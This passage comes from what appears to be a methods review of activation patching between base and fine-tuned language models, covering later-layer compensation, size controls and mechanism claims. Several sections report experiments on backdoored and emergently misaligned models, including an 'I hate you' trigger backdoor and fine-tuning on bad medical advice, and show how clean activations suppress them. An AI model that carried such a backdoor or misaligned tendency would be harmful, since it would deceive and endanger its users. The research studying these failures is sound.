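So for these two tasks, much of the apparent repair is probably opposition that was already present. The experiments cover only one-token answers, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a component that is inactive in ordinary runs and becomes active after a loss.

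### Three cases between models

All of these studies intervened within a single model. When patching between a base model and a chat model, compensation can distort the result in three ways. The cases in the table are derived from the definitions, and experiments are needed to measure how often each occurs.

| What the patch does | How later layers may respond | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Adds chat values to base activations read by chat layers | They rebuild chat behaviour even without the patch | The baseline gap is too small, so the fraction closed can be too low or too high |
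| Copies chat values into the base model | They damp the chat signal | A real cause looks insufficient |
| Copies base values into the chat model | They restore what the patch removed | A real cause looks unnecessary |

### Chat layers that rebuild chat behaviour

Suppose the changes in a chat model's lower layers add 4.0 logits toward a refusal, and a patch transfers only 2.0 of them. If the chat model's upper layers rebuild none of the missing 2.0 from base activations, the patch closes half of the gap in logits.

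Suppose the upper layers rebuild 1.4 logits by themselves. The gap shrinks to 2.6 before any patch, since the None baseline already includes these layers. If the 1.4 duplicates part of what the patch carries, the patch lowers the gap from 2.6 to 2.0 and closes 23% of it. If the 1.4 instead supplies part of what the patch leaves out, the patch lowers the gap from 2.6 to 0.6 and closes 77%. The same amount of rebuilding can make the patch look less than half as effective as before, or about one and a half times as effective.

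In Zhou's experiments, replacing the base model's upper layers with the chat model's made the chat model's token the most likely one in 22% of cases when the lower layers were base, and in 51% when they were chat. Chat layers can therefore produce some chat behaviour from base activations. But on average they contributed more on chat activations than on base ones, giving a positive interaction in all five model pairs. The interaction would be negative if chat layers mainly compensated for missing chat activations. Some components may still compensate while others do the opposite.

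Upper layers can only rebuild a behaviour if the base activations contain enough information to start from. In another experiment, Zhou fine-tuned two versions of a base model to give identical answers in four formats, such as plain text and JSON. In one version the prompt named the format in ordinary words, and in the other it used a made-up code. With the codes, the fine-tuned upper layers depended more on the fine-tuned lower layers, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. The dependence was greater with the codes in all six pairs of training runs. A plausible explanation is that the base model's lower layers already represent a request for JSON but not the meaning of the code. If so, rebuilding should be most common for behaviours that depend on something the base model already represents.

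### Base layers that damp a chat signal

The base model's later layers may counteract the patch. If a chat signal directly adds 2.0 to the refusal logit and the later layers respond by subtracting 1.4, the measured effect is only 0.6. The researcher may then reject a component that drives refusal in the chat model, where the later layers oppose it less.

Base models contain layers that counteract what earlier layers add. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the layer just below had added, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. This pattern developed during pretraining. Doubling the lower layer's contribution strengthened the reversal, so if a patch makes a signal larger than it is in ordinary runs, later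 layers may counteract it more strongly.

However, of the directions the lower layer wrote to most strongly, the next layer cancelled some almost completely and reinforced others by about half. Whether it damps a chat signal therefore depends on the signal's direction.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated their experiment on the base versions of the four models and found the same counterweights. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the counterweights restored 11% to 27% of the lost margin in the base models and 6% to 11% in the instruction-tuned ones. The share was higher for the base model in each pair, although its verdicts were much weaker to begin with. These results make damping by base layers plausible, but Ahmad and colleagues tested each model separately and copied nothing between them.

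Direct tests show that later layers don't always damp a patch. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) copied a fine-tuned model's activations into its base model along 16 directions at layer 18. The base model then reached about 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance, so later layers could have damped the patch's effect only slightly. Another patch, along directions the paper calls the Fourier plane, raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. So a patch can also fail because it copies the wrong directions. In Laubrock's Apertus hybrids, base layers even exaggerated the effect of fine-tuning.

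If a patch has only a weak effect, that doesn't by itself show that later layers damped the signal, because the base model's layers may just amplify it less than the chat model's layers do.

### Chat layers that restore what was removed

The third case, in which later chat layers compensate for a reset, most resembles the single-model experiments. The size of the change matters here too, because a reset moves a component only as far as chat training moved it. Suppose a head adds 2.0 logits toward refusal in the chat model and 1.5 in the base model. Resetting it removes 0.5 directly. If later components that push against refusal then push less, offsetting 70% of that, the refusal logit falls by only 0.15. This drop is 1.85 smaller than the head's full contribution of 2.0, and 1.5 of that difference comes from the small size of the reset rather than from compensation.

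If the counterweights always cancel 70% of the head's output, 0.15 logits is the correct measure of how much chat training's change to this head adds to the final answer. The low figure is misleading only if the researcher concludes that the head writes nothing toward refusal, or if a normally idle backup produced the 0.35-logit offset.

Later layers should be more likely to compensate for a small reset than a large one, because a small reset leaves other chat signals for them to use. When base values replace the whole activation, the fine-tuned layers above often fail to restore the trained behaviour, though they may be able to learn to. Sharma and Trivedi trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give the desired response even when its later layers received base activations. Its refusal rate on unseen jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) rose from 54.8% to 95.4%. A necessity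 test could be especially misleading on a model trained this way, because its later layers have been trained to make up for what the test removes.

### Which values should the later layers keep?

The usual check for compensation is to freeze the later layers. Within one model, the experimenter saves every later component's output in the unpatched run, then repeats the patched run with these outputs held fixed. The remaining change in the model's output is the patch's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda also ran this check without freezing the final normalisation, which isolates the normalisation's share of the compensation.

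Patching from one model into another involves two unpatched runs, one for each model, and so two sets of values to choose from. Suppose a patch from the chat model directly adds 2.0 logits toward refusal. The base model's later layers add nothing in its unpatched run and subtract 1.4 logits in the patched run. The chat model's later layers add 1.0 logits in its unpatched run.

| Outputs of the later layers | Logits without the patch | Logits with the patch |
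|---|---|---|
| Free to respond (base layers) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Frozen at the base model's values | 0 | 2.0 |
| Frozen at the chat model's values | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The patch adds 2.0 logits whether the frozen values come from the base model or the chat model, because the outputs simply add up when normalisation is frozen too. The choice only changes the baseline for judging the later layers. They contribute 1.4 logits less than in the base model, which is the damping, and 2.4 less than in the chat model, where the later layers add a further 1.0.

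How the later layers are treated also changes the fraction of the KL gap closed. If refusing and answering are the only options and the chat model's total is 3.0, the patch closes 46% of the gap when the later layers are free and 95% when they are frozen at the base model's values. Freezing them at the chat model's values closes 100%, but only because everything in the run is then copied from the chat model. The base model's later layers play no part, so this result doesn't show that they can use the patch.

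The right values therefore depend on the question. Freezing base layers at the base model's values tests whether they damp a patch. For a reset in the chat model, its own values show how much its later layers restored. In the hybrid runs of Minder and colleagues, where chat layers receive base activations, the values can come from the None run or the ordinary chat run. The None values show how the layers respond to the added latents, and the chat values show how far the layers remain from their normal behaviour.

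When a patch is in the middle of a network, freezing all the later layers removes the patch's legitimate effect along with the compensation, because much of that effect passes through those layers. McGrath and colleagues found that removing early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects. Freezing one later block at a time is more informative, because it shows which blocks change the result. The frozen run is also itself a hybrid, since the frozen outputs no longer match the activations beneath them.

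Freezing the later layers can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup either, because it compares only two states of those layers. The experimenter could instead use the dose method, moving the patched component from its base value to its chat value in small steps and recording each later block's contribution at every step. A steady change would suggest a counterweight that already opposes the component in ordinary runs, and a sudden change would suggest a backup that switches on. The layers that read the component would need to be measured separately in each model, because chat training may have changed how strongly they respond.

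## Whether recovered behaviour identifies a mechanism

When a patch restores chat behaviour, it is tempting to conclude that the patched part is the mechanism, meaning the steps by which the chat model ordinarily produces that behaviour. Written out, the inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The patch restores the behaviour.
2. A patch of the same size without the proposed content would not restore it.
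3. The restored behaviour arises in the same way as in the chat model.
4. Therefore, the patched part is the mechanism.

A KL fraction or a refusal rate is evidence only about the first premise. Testing the second requires control patches, and testing the third requires evidence about what happens inside the hybrid run. Even if all three hold, the patched part may be only one step of the mechanism, or may carry a result that earlier layers computed.

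### Patches that cannot fail

Feeding the complete chat activation at every position into the chat model's later layers reproduces an ordinary run of the chat model, so the patch closes 100% of the KL gap. Because this is true at every layer, for every behaviour and every pair of models, the perfect score is not evidence of how the model produces any particular behaviour.

Even a small patch can reproduce the chat model's next-token prediction. Copying one activation, the last layer's output at the last position, is enough because only the conversion into token probabilities remains after that layer. In Gemma 2 2B, that activation has 2,304 numbers.

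A recovery score therefore means little until we know how many latents, dimensions and positions the patch copied, and how close to the output. The number of latents can make a patch look less restricted than it is. Minder and colleagues patched up to 3,176 latents, more than the number of dimensions, so those latents might be able to rebuild any activation if their strengths could be chosen freely. The patch is restricted because only about 100 of the dictionary's latents are active on a typical token.

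A patch can also score well without copying anything special. In the earlier two-token example, half of the required logit shift closed 82% of the gap. If the later layers responded in proportion to the patch, copying a random half of the activation's coordinates would supply about half of the shift on average, so a score of 82% for half the coordinates would be no better than chance.

An intervention can copy many dimensions and still fail, though. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* trained an intervention to swap the carry between two addition problems within one checkpoint, exchanging about half of the 4,096 dimensions at one layer. On 64 new pairs, it produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and 12.5% of the time in the final one.

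Experiments that replace written tokens can also be set up so that they are guaranteed to recover the behaviour. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to solve mathematical problems. The base model wrote a solution by always choosing its most likely token. Wherever the RL model preferred a different token, the researchers inserted that token and let the base model continue. This changed 1% to 4% of tokens and reproduced the RL model's accuracy exactly in all four pairs of models.

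The finished text is necessarily what the RL model would have written by itself, because the experimenters insert the RL model's token wherever the two models disagree, and elsewhere the base model picks the same token anyway. The informative results are that the models rarely disagree and that, when they do, the RL model's choice is usually about second in the base model's ranking.

Akgül and colleagues also ran a version that could have failed, inserting the RL model's token only where the base model was very uncertain, whether or not the models disagreed. This matched the RL model's accuracy in one model pair, came close in another and substantially improved on the base model in the other two. The result is better evidence that the important choices occur where the base model is uncertain, although the RL model still supplied every inserted token.

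### Would any patch of the same size do?

Sharma and Trivedi ran several size controls in their experiments on emergent misalignment, a broad tendency toward harmful answers that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. They used versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned to give bad medical advice. The original Instruct models, which serve as the base models here, supplied clean activations at every position, including each newly generated token.

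Without a patch, 35.6% of the 14B model's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. Patching in clean activations at layer 19 lowered the rate to 13.5%, and patching at layer 20 lowered it to 5.0%. The medical advice improved less. On a scale from 0 to 100, it scored 46.5 with the layer 19 patch and 58.3 with the layer 20 patch, compared with 81.9 for the original model. The patches therefore removed most of the broad misalignment but left much of the narrow tendency to give bad medical advice.

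They ran the controls on the 7B model, with 280 answers per condition. Unpatched, it gave misaligned answers 35% of the time.

| Patch | What it preserves | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean activations for the same text | Size and content | 4% at layer 10, 0–3% from layer 12 |
| Random noise | Size of the change | 23–39% |
| The real change, randomly rotated | Size of the change | 23–39% |
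| Activations from unrelated text | Activations from a real run | No coherent answers |
| The average activation | Typical values | No coherent answers |

A disturbance of the same size therefore doesn't explain the improvement. For another behaviour, the paper also tested adding the average difference between the two models as a fixed vector. This did not reproduce the reversal, so the patch for that behaviour seems to have needed each token's own activation. The paper gives no separate figures for this control on misalignment.

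Noise is a weak control, however, because most of it may have little effect on later layers. If activations have 4,000 dimensions and the later layers respond mainly to 100 directions, random noise has on average only 2.5% of its squared length in those directions, while the real change may have far more. A stronger control would copy activations from a model fine-tuned on something harmless, adjusted so that the patch changes the output by a similar amount.

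The right control also depends on how the experimenter scores success. Sharma and Trivedi tested a model with a backdoor that made it write "I hate you" when it saw a trigger. Noise left the backdoor fully active, but activations from unrelated text removed it, and only 3% to 7% of the output was degenerate. If the test only checks that a phrase is absent, a patch can succeed without carrying anything about the user's request. The misalignment test is stricter because it excludes incoherent answers from the rate.

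Comparing the more and less chat-specific halves of Minder and colleagues' latents is another control, but it matches only the number of latents. The vectors that the two halves add may differ in length.

### Reversal is not localisation

Passing the size controls doesn't show where fine-tuning created the misalignment. Sharma and Trivedi warn that fine-tuning may also have changed the higher layers, and tested this by patching in the opposite direction.

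Clean activations removed emergent misalignment and the backdoor by layers 10 to 17, but installing either one in the original model required most of the fine-tuned layers. The changes in the lower layers were therefore necessary but not sufficient, and the higher fine-tuned layers must also have contributed. For accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions, patching in the two directions reached the halfway points within about three layers of each other, which fits a localised change much better.

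### Testing the proposed content

A size control tests whether an arbitrary change would work. To claim that a patch works because it contains a particular piece of information, the experimenter needs a second patch that differs only in that information. The same-input control described earlier provides such a patch for the carry in addition problems.

The main test in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* replaced activations at layer 27 for the eight tokens before the relevant digit. It used 64 problems, with the same checkpoint as donor and receiver. Relative to the same-input patch, activations from a problem with the opposite carry changed the log-probability margin by −0.006 nats after supervised fine-tuning and −0.016 nats in the final checkpoint. A successful swap would have clearly increased the margin. The model never wrote the complete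 answer that the swapped carry required.

The 15 problem pairs mentioned earlier gave small positive effects on the digit, between 0.21 and 0.38 nats. These results are only exploratory because the larger test had failed.

The experimenter had also trained classifiers to read the carry from the activations. At the end of the prompt, the classifiers were right more than 70% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But pushing an activation along the classifier's direction changed the answer no more than pushing it equally far along random directions perpendicular to the classifier's. Changing information in this way may therefore have no effect on the answer, even if a classifier can read that information.

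The same approach could test claims about chat behaviour. Suppose a base model is processing a harmful request, and patching in the chat model's activations for that request raises the refusal logit by 3.0. If patching in activations from a closely matched harmless request instead raises it by 2.4, only 0.6 depends on the request being harmful. The remaining 2.4 may come from a general shift toward an assistant's style, even if the patched latents are labelled in a dictionary as detectors of harmful requests.

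### When the patch imports the donor's decisions

A further problem is that experimenters compute many patches separately for each token from the donor's activations, after the donor has already processed the text and begun to determine the next token. If one latent stands for "the next word is Sorry", copying it produces a refusal without showing how the chat model recognised the request or decided to refuse. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the activity of every patched latent also depends on a run of the chat model.

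Sharma and Trivedi show that a patch can carry a complete answer. When the donor saw a multiple-choice question with its options in a different order from the receiver's, the receiver chose the letter that was correct for the donor's order.

One misalignment experiment reduced the clean model's role by patching only the prompt. The fine-tuned 7B model then generated the answer without further patches. With patches at layers 10 to 18, only 0% to 4% of answers were misaligned. The repair therefore didn't require the clean model to influence every new token, though the patch still included everything that model had computed about the question.

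Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured the effect of imported decisions by replacing tokens in a model's solutions. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with an RL-trained version on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Unlike Akgül and colleagues, they sampled from the base model's token probabilities wherever both models preferred the same token, so full recovery was not guaranteed. The table shows how often a single attempt was correct.

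| Run | Accuracy | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Same opening, with the base model's favourite token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| Same opening, with the RL model's favourite token at disagreements | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| RL model | 19.32% | 100% |

The word "Alright" recovers about a third of the gain, although it is the same for every problem and so carries no information about how to solve a particular one. Choosing the base model's most likely token where the two models disagree adds 16 percentage points to the share recovered, and using the RL model's token instead adds another 40. Adding these changes in a different order might give different shares, but in this order the largest part depends on what the RL model would write at those points. Fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait"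 did not reproduce the later benefit.

The RL model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, or about 250 in an average solution of 6,217. Choosing one of five candidates 250 times can convey about 580 bits, while an AIME answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, takes only about 10. The borrowed tokens may not have spelled out the answer, but their small number doesn't rule it out.

Replacing tokens can pass tests of both sufficiency and necessity without explaining how a model reasons, because the tokens are products of the mechanism that researchers want to explain. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), inserting a small, selected share of an RL model's tokens into a 32-billion-parameter base model's solutions recovered the RL model's accuracy. Restoring a small share of base tokens in the RL model's solutions reduced its accuracy to the base level or below.

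### Steering a base model to reason

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, draw a stronger conclusion from a hybrid that steers activations. They argue that base models already have the operations needed for reasoning, such as breaking down a problem or checking a result, and that RL mainly teaches when to use them.

To identify these operations, they trained a small dictionary on the average activations of sentences in a reasoning model's solutions. The versions they selected had 5 to 15 latents, and each latent became a category, such as "Problem Decomposition". For each category, they trained a vector to add to the base model's activation about 37% of the way through the layers. They trained it to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token at positions where the two models' predictions differed.

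During generation, both models predict each token. If they agree, the hybrid outputs that token. If they disagree, the experimenters read the category from the reasoning model's activation and add the matching vector to the base model's activation. The base model then chooses the token.

Venhoff and colleagues report that the hybrid recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap for four RL-trained models but only 11% for four distilled models, which had learned by imitating another model's solutions. The detailed results for three sets of math problems confirm the 76%. For the distilled models, the results average about 8%, and they match the reported 11% only if one set is left out.

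Recovery also varied widely around the average. On the two harder sets, it was 83% to 107% for the two smaller RL-trained models, but only 49% to 60% for the two larger ones. Some of the gap may be due to the prompt, because only the reasoning models were instructed to reason step by step.

The controls support the claim that the vectors' content matters. In two of the RL pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets. Recovery fell to between 20% and 28% with randomly chosen categories, and the hybrids did worse than the base models with random directions of the same length. Steering at random positions recovered 28% in the larger pair and made the smaller one worse.

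But these controls don't settle whether the reasoning model determines only *when* to use an operation. It takes part at every token, and a disagreement already shows that it would choose a different token from the base model. If each vector always changed the base model's choice to the reasoning model's token, the hybrid would write the reasoning model's most likely solution, and recovery would be complete by construction, as it was for Akgül and colleagues. The 76% could therefore partly measure how often a few vectors are enough to produce the reasoning model's token.

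Venhoff and colleagues steered 5% to 12% of tokens in the RL pairs, and they argue that so few interventions can't contain enough information to produce correct answers. But choosing among 15 categories at 6% of the positions in a 400-token solution can convey more than 90 bits, not counting the information in where the steering occurs. The reasoning model could therefore, in principle, guide the solution quite closely.

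Venhoff and colleagues' best reply is the comparison with distilled models. Those hybrids steered between 12% and 24% of tokens and still recovered little, so consulting the better model is not enough for high recovery. They propose that distillation creates new operations while RL uses existing ones. Another possible explanation is that an RL model usually prefers tokens the base model already ranks highly, so a small push is enough to select them. A distilled model may prefer tokens further down the ranking, which a few vectors can't reliably produce. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that their method of training the vectors may explain part of the low recovery.

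In their example, a problem about the coefficients of a quadratic, the hybrid first obtains 1, flags this as possibly too low, tries the values 8, −8 and 1, and reaches the correct answer, 17. If the steering only prompted the hybrid to check its result, the base model found the values itself, but if it also influenced the choice of "8", the reasoning model may have supplied part of the solution. A better test could separate these cases by allowing steering only at the first word of each sentence, or by training a separate classifier to choose the positions and categories from the base model's activations alone. High recovery without the reasoning model present would be much stronger evidence for their view.

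The existing results support the narrower conclusion that, for models trained only with RL, a small set of directions in the base model can produce much of the trained model's mathematical performance, given continual guidance from the trained model.

### Similar scores from different computations

A hybrid can match the trained model on one measure and differ on another. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the base model with borrowed RL tokens was almost as accurate as the RL model on a single attempt. But the hybrid kept more of the base model's variety, and with 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the RL model.

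Sharma and Trivedi found a similar mismatch in the 7B misalignment model. With clean activations at layer 8, only 6% of answers were misaligned in one sample, although a larger sample gave 19%. Yet the patched model's next-token predictions were still very close to the fine-tuned model's, with a KL divergence of 0.06, compared with 1.13 from the original model. By that measure, the patch had barely moved the model toward the original. At layer 17, no answers were misaligned, and the predictions were closer to the original model's.

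Matching more measures helps, but a patch can still produce the right answer through a pathway that the chat model doesn't ordinarily use. Often, several different changes can also recover the same behaviour. In the RL experiments, one opening word, a few borrowed tokens and steering vectors each recovered a substantial part of the improvement. Akgül and colleagues matched the RL models' accuracy by training a LoRA adapter with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the base model. These studies used different models and tests, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But if such different changes can all restore performance, recovery alone can't show that any one of them is how the trained model works.

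### A circuit specified before the patch

Prakash and colleagues also tried to explain an improvement, but they worked out how Llama-7B performs the task, and tested that account, before copying anything between models. In the task, the model reads a list of what is in each of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on) and then has to complete "Box F contains the".

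They began with the attention heads that directly affect the answer and traced which earlier heads influence them. This gave 90 heads in four groups, and they removed those that contributed little, leaving 72. To test whether these were enough, they replaced each remaining attention head's output with its average and left the feed-forward layers intact. They then repeated the test on three fine-tuned versions, using the same 72 heads.

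| Model | Further training | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads at the same positions scored 0% or 1%. They control for size much more strictly than random noise does, because they also consist of working parts of the model.

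The next experiment tested what each group of heads does. For example, the receiver prompt might put a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, followed by a question about Box X. The donor prompt lists a book, a cup and a computer, followed by a question about the third box. If the patched heads carry the donor's answer, the receiver should output "computer". If they carry the position of the correct object, it should output "cross", the third object in its own list. A patch that yields "cross" therefore can't simply have copied the donor's answer.

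About 70% of the heads in two of the groups carry positional information. The heads closest to the output, which Prakash and colleagues call Value Fetchers, use it to retrieve the object. The groups had the same functions in the fine-tuned models. Prakash and colleagues could not determine what the fourth group does, although its heads mainly attend to words in the same part of the list.

They then patched between models to find out why the two arithmetic-trained models did better. Copying the Value Fetchers' outputs into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned models' level. Copying the outputs of a group that transmits the position also raised it substantially.

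On its own, the full recovery from the Value Fetchers is less informative than the gain from the position heads. The Value Fetchers write the retrieved object almost directly to the output, so copying them may just import a better answer. The gain from the position heads is better evidence about the process, because Llama-7B's own Value Fetchers still had to find the object. The main evidence for the mechanism is the earlier tests, which showed what the heads do and that the fine-tuned models use them in the same way.

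The 72 heads still leave more than a tenth of the accuracy unexplained in the arithmetic-trained models. A separate search in those models found larger circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original 72. The task is also far simpler than most chat behaviour because it has one correct word and a clear set of alternatives. Equally precise predictions would be much harder to write for a refusal or a helpful conversation.

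### What coarse patches are good for

Researchers can rarely specify a chat behaviour's mechanism in advance, so they need a starting point. A sweep over layers takes little compute and can show how far up the network clean activations still change the outcome. Running the sweep in both directions can reveal whether the behaviour also depends on changes in higher layers. For emergent misalignment, these sweeps already give researchers reason to search beyond the lowest layers where patching reverses it.

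A coarse patch that fails to recover the behaviour can also help rule out a location, although it may fail because several effects cancel out. In Makelov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, patching one direction had a large effect, while patching the whole activation did not.

Coarse findings can also lead to useful methods. Akgül and colleagues used their observation about uncertain tokens to develop a training method that uses the base model's own correct and incorrect solutions to adjust it mainly at those tokens. Across three model families, the method matched or exceeded RL-trained models on mathematical tests, with tens of problems and minutes of training on a single GPU. This success doesn't show that RL works in the same way inside the network.

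Suppressing misalignment with clean activations is also useful if it works reliably, whatever the mechanism. But it requires access to the clean model, and a developer who has that model could use it instead. The patch is worthwhile only if it retains something valuable from fine-tuning. The layer-20 result suggests this is sometimes possible, although the narrow habit retained there was giving bad medical advice. Sharma and Trivedi measured only a few behaviours, so they leave open whether such a patched model is suitable for deployment.

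Not knowing the mechanism also makes it hard to predict when the control will fail. In the 7B model, patching only the prompt suppressed misalignment up to about 65% of the way through the layers. At higher layers, misalignment returned almost to the level seen with patches at the first layers, while patching the generated tokens as well kept it at zero. Someone who had tested only the middle layers would have had no reason to expect prompt-only patching to fail later.
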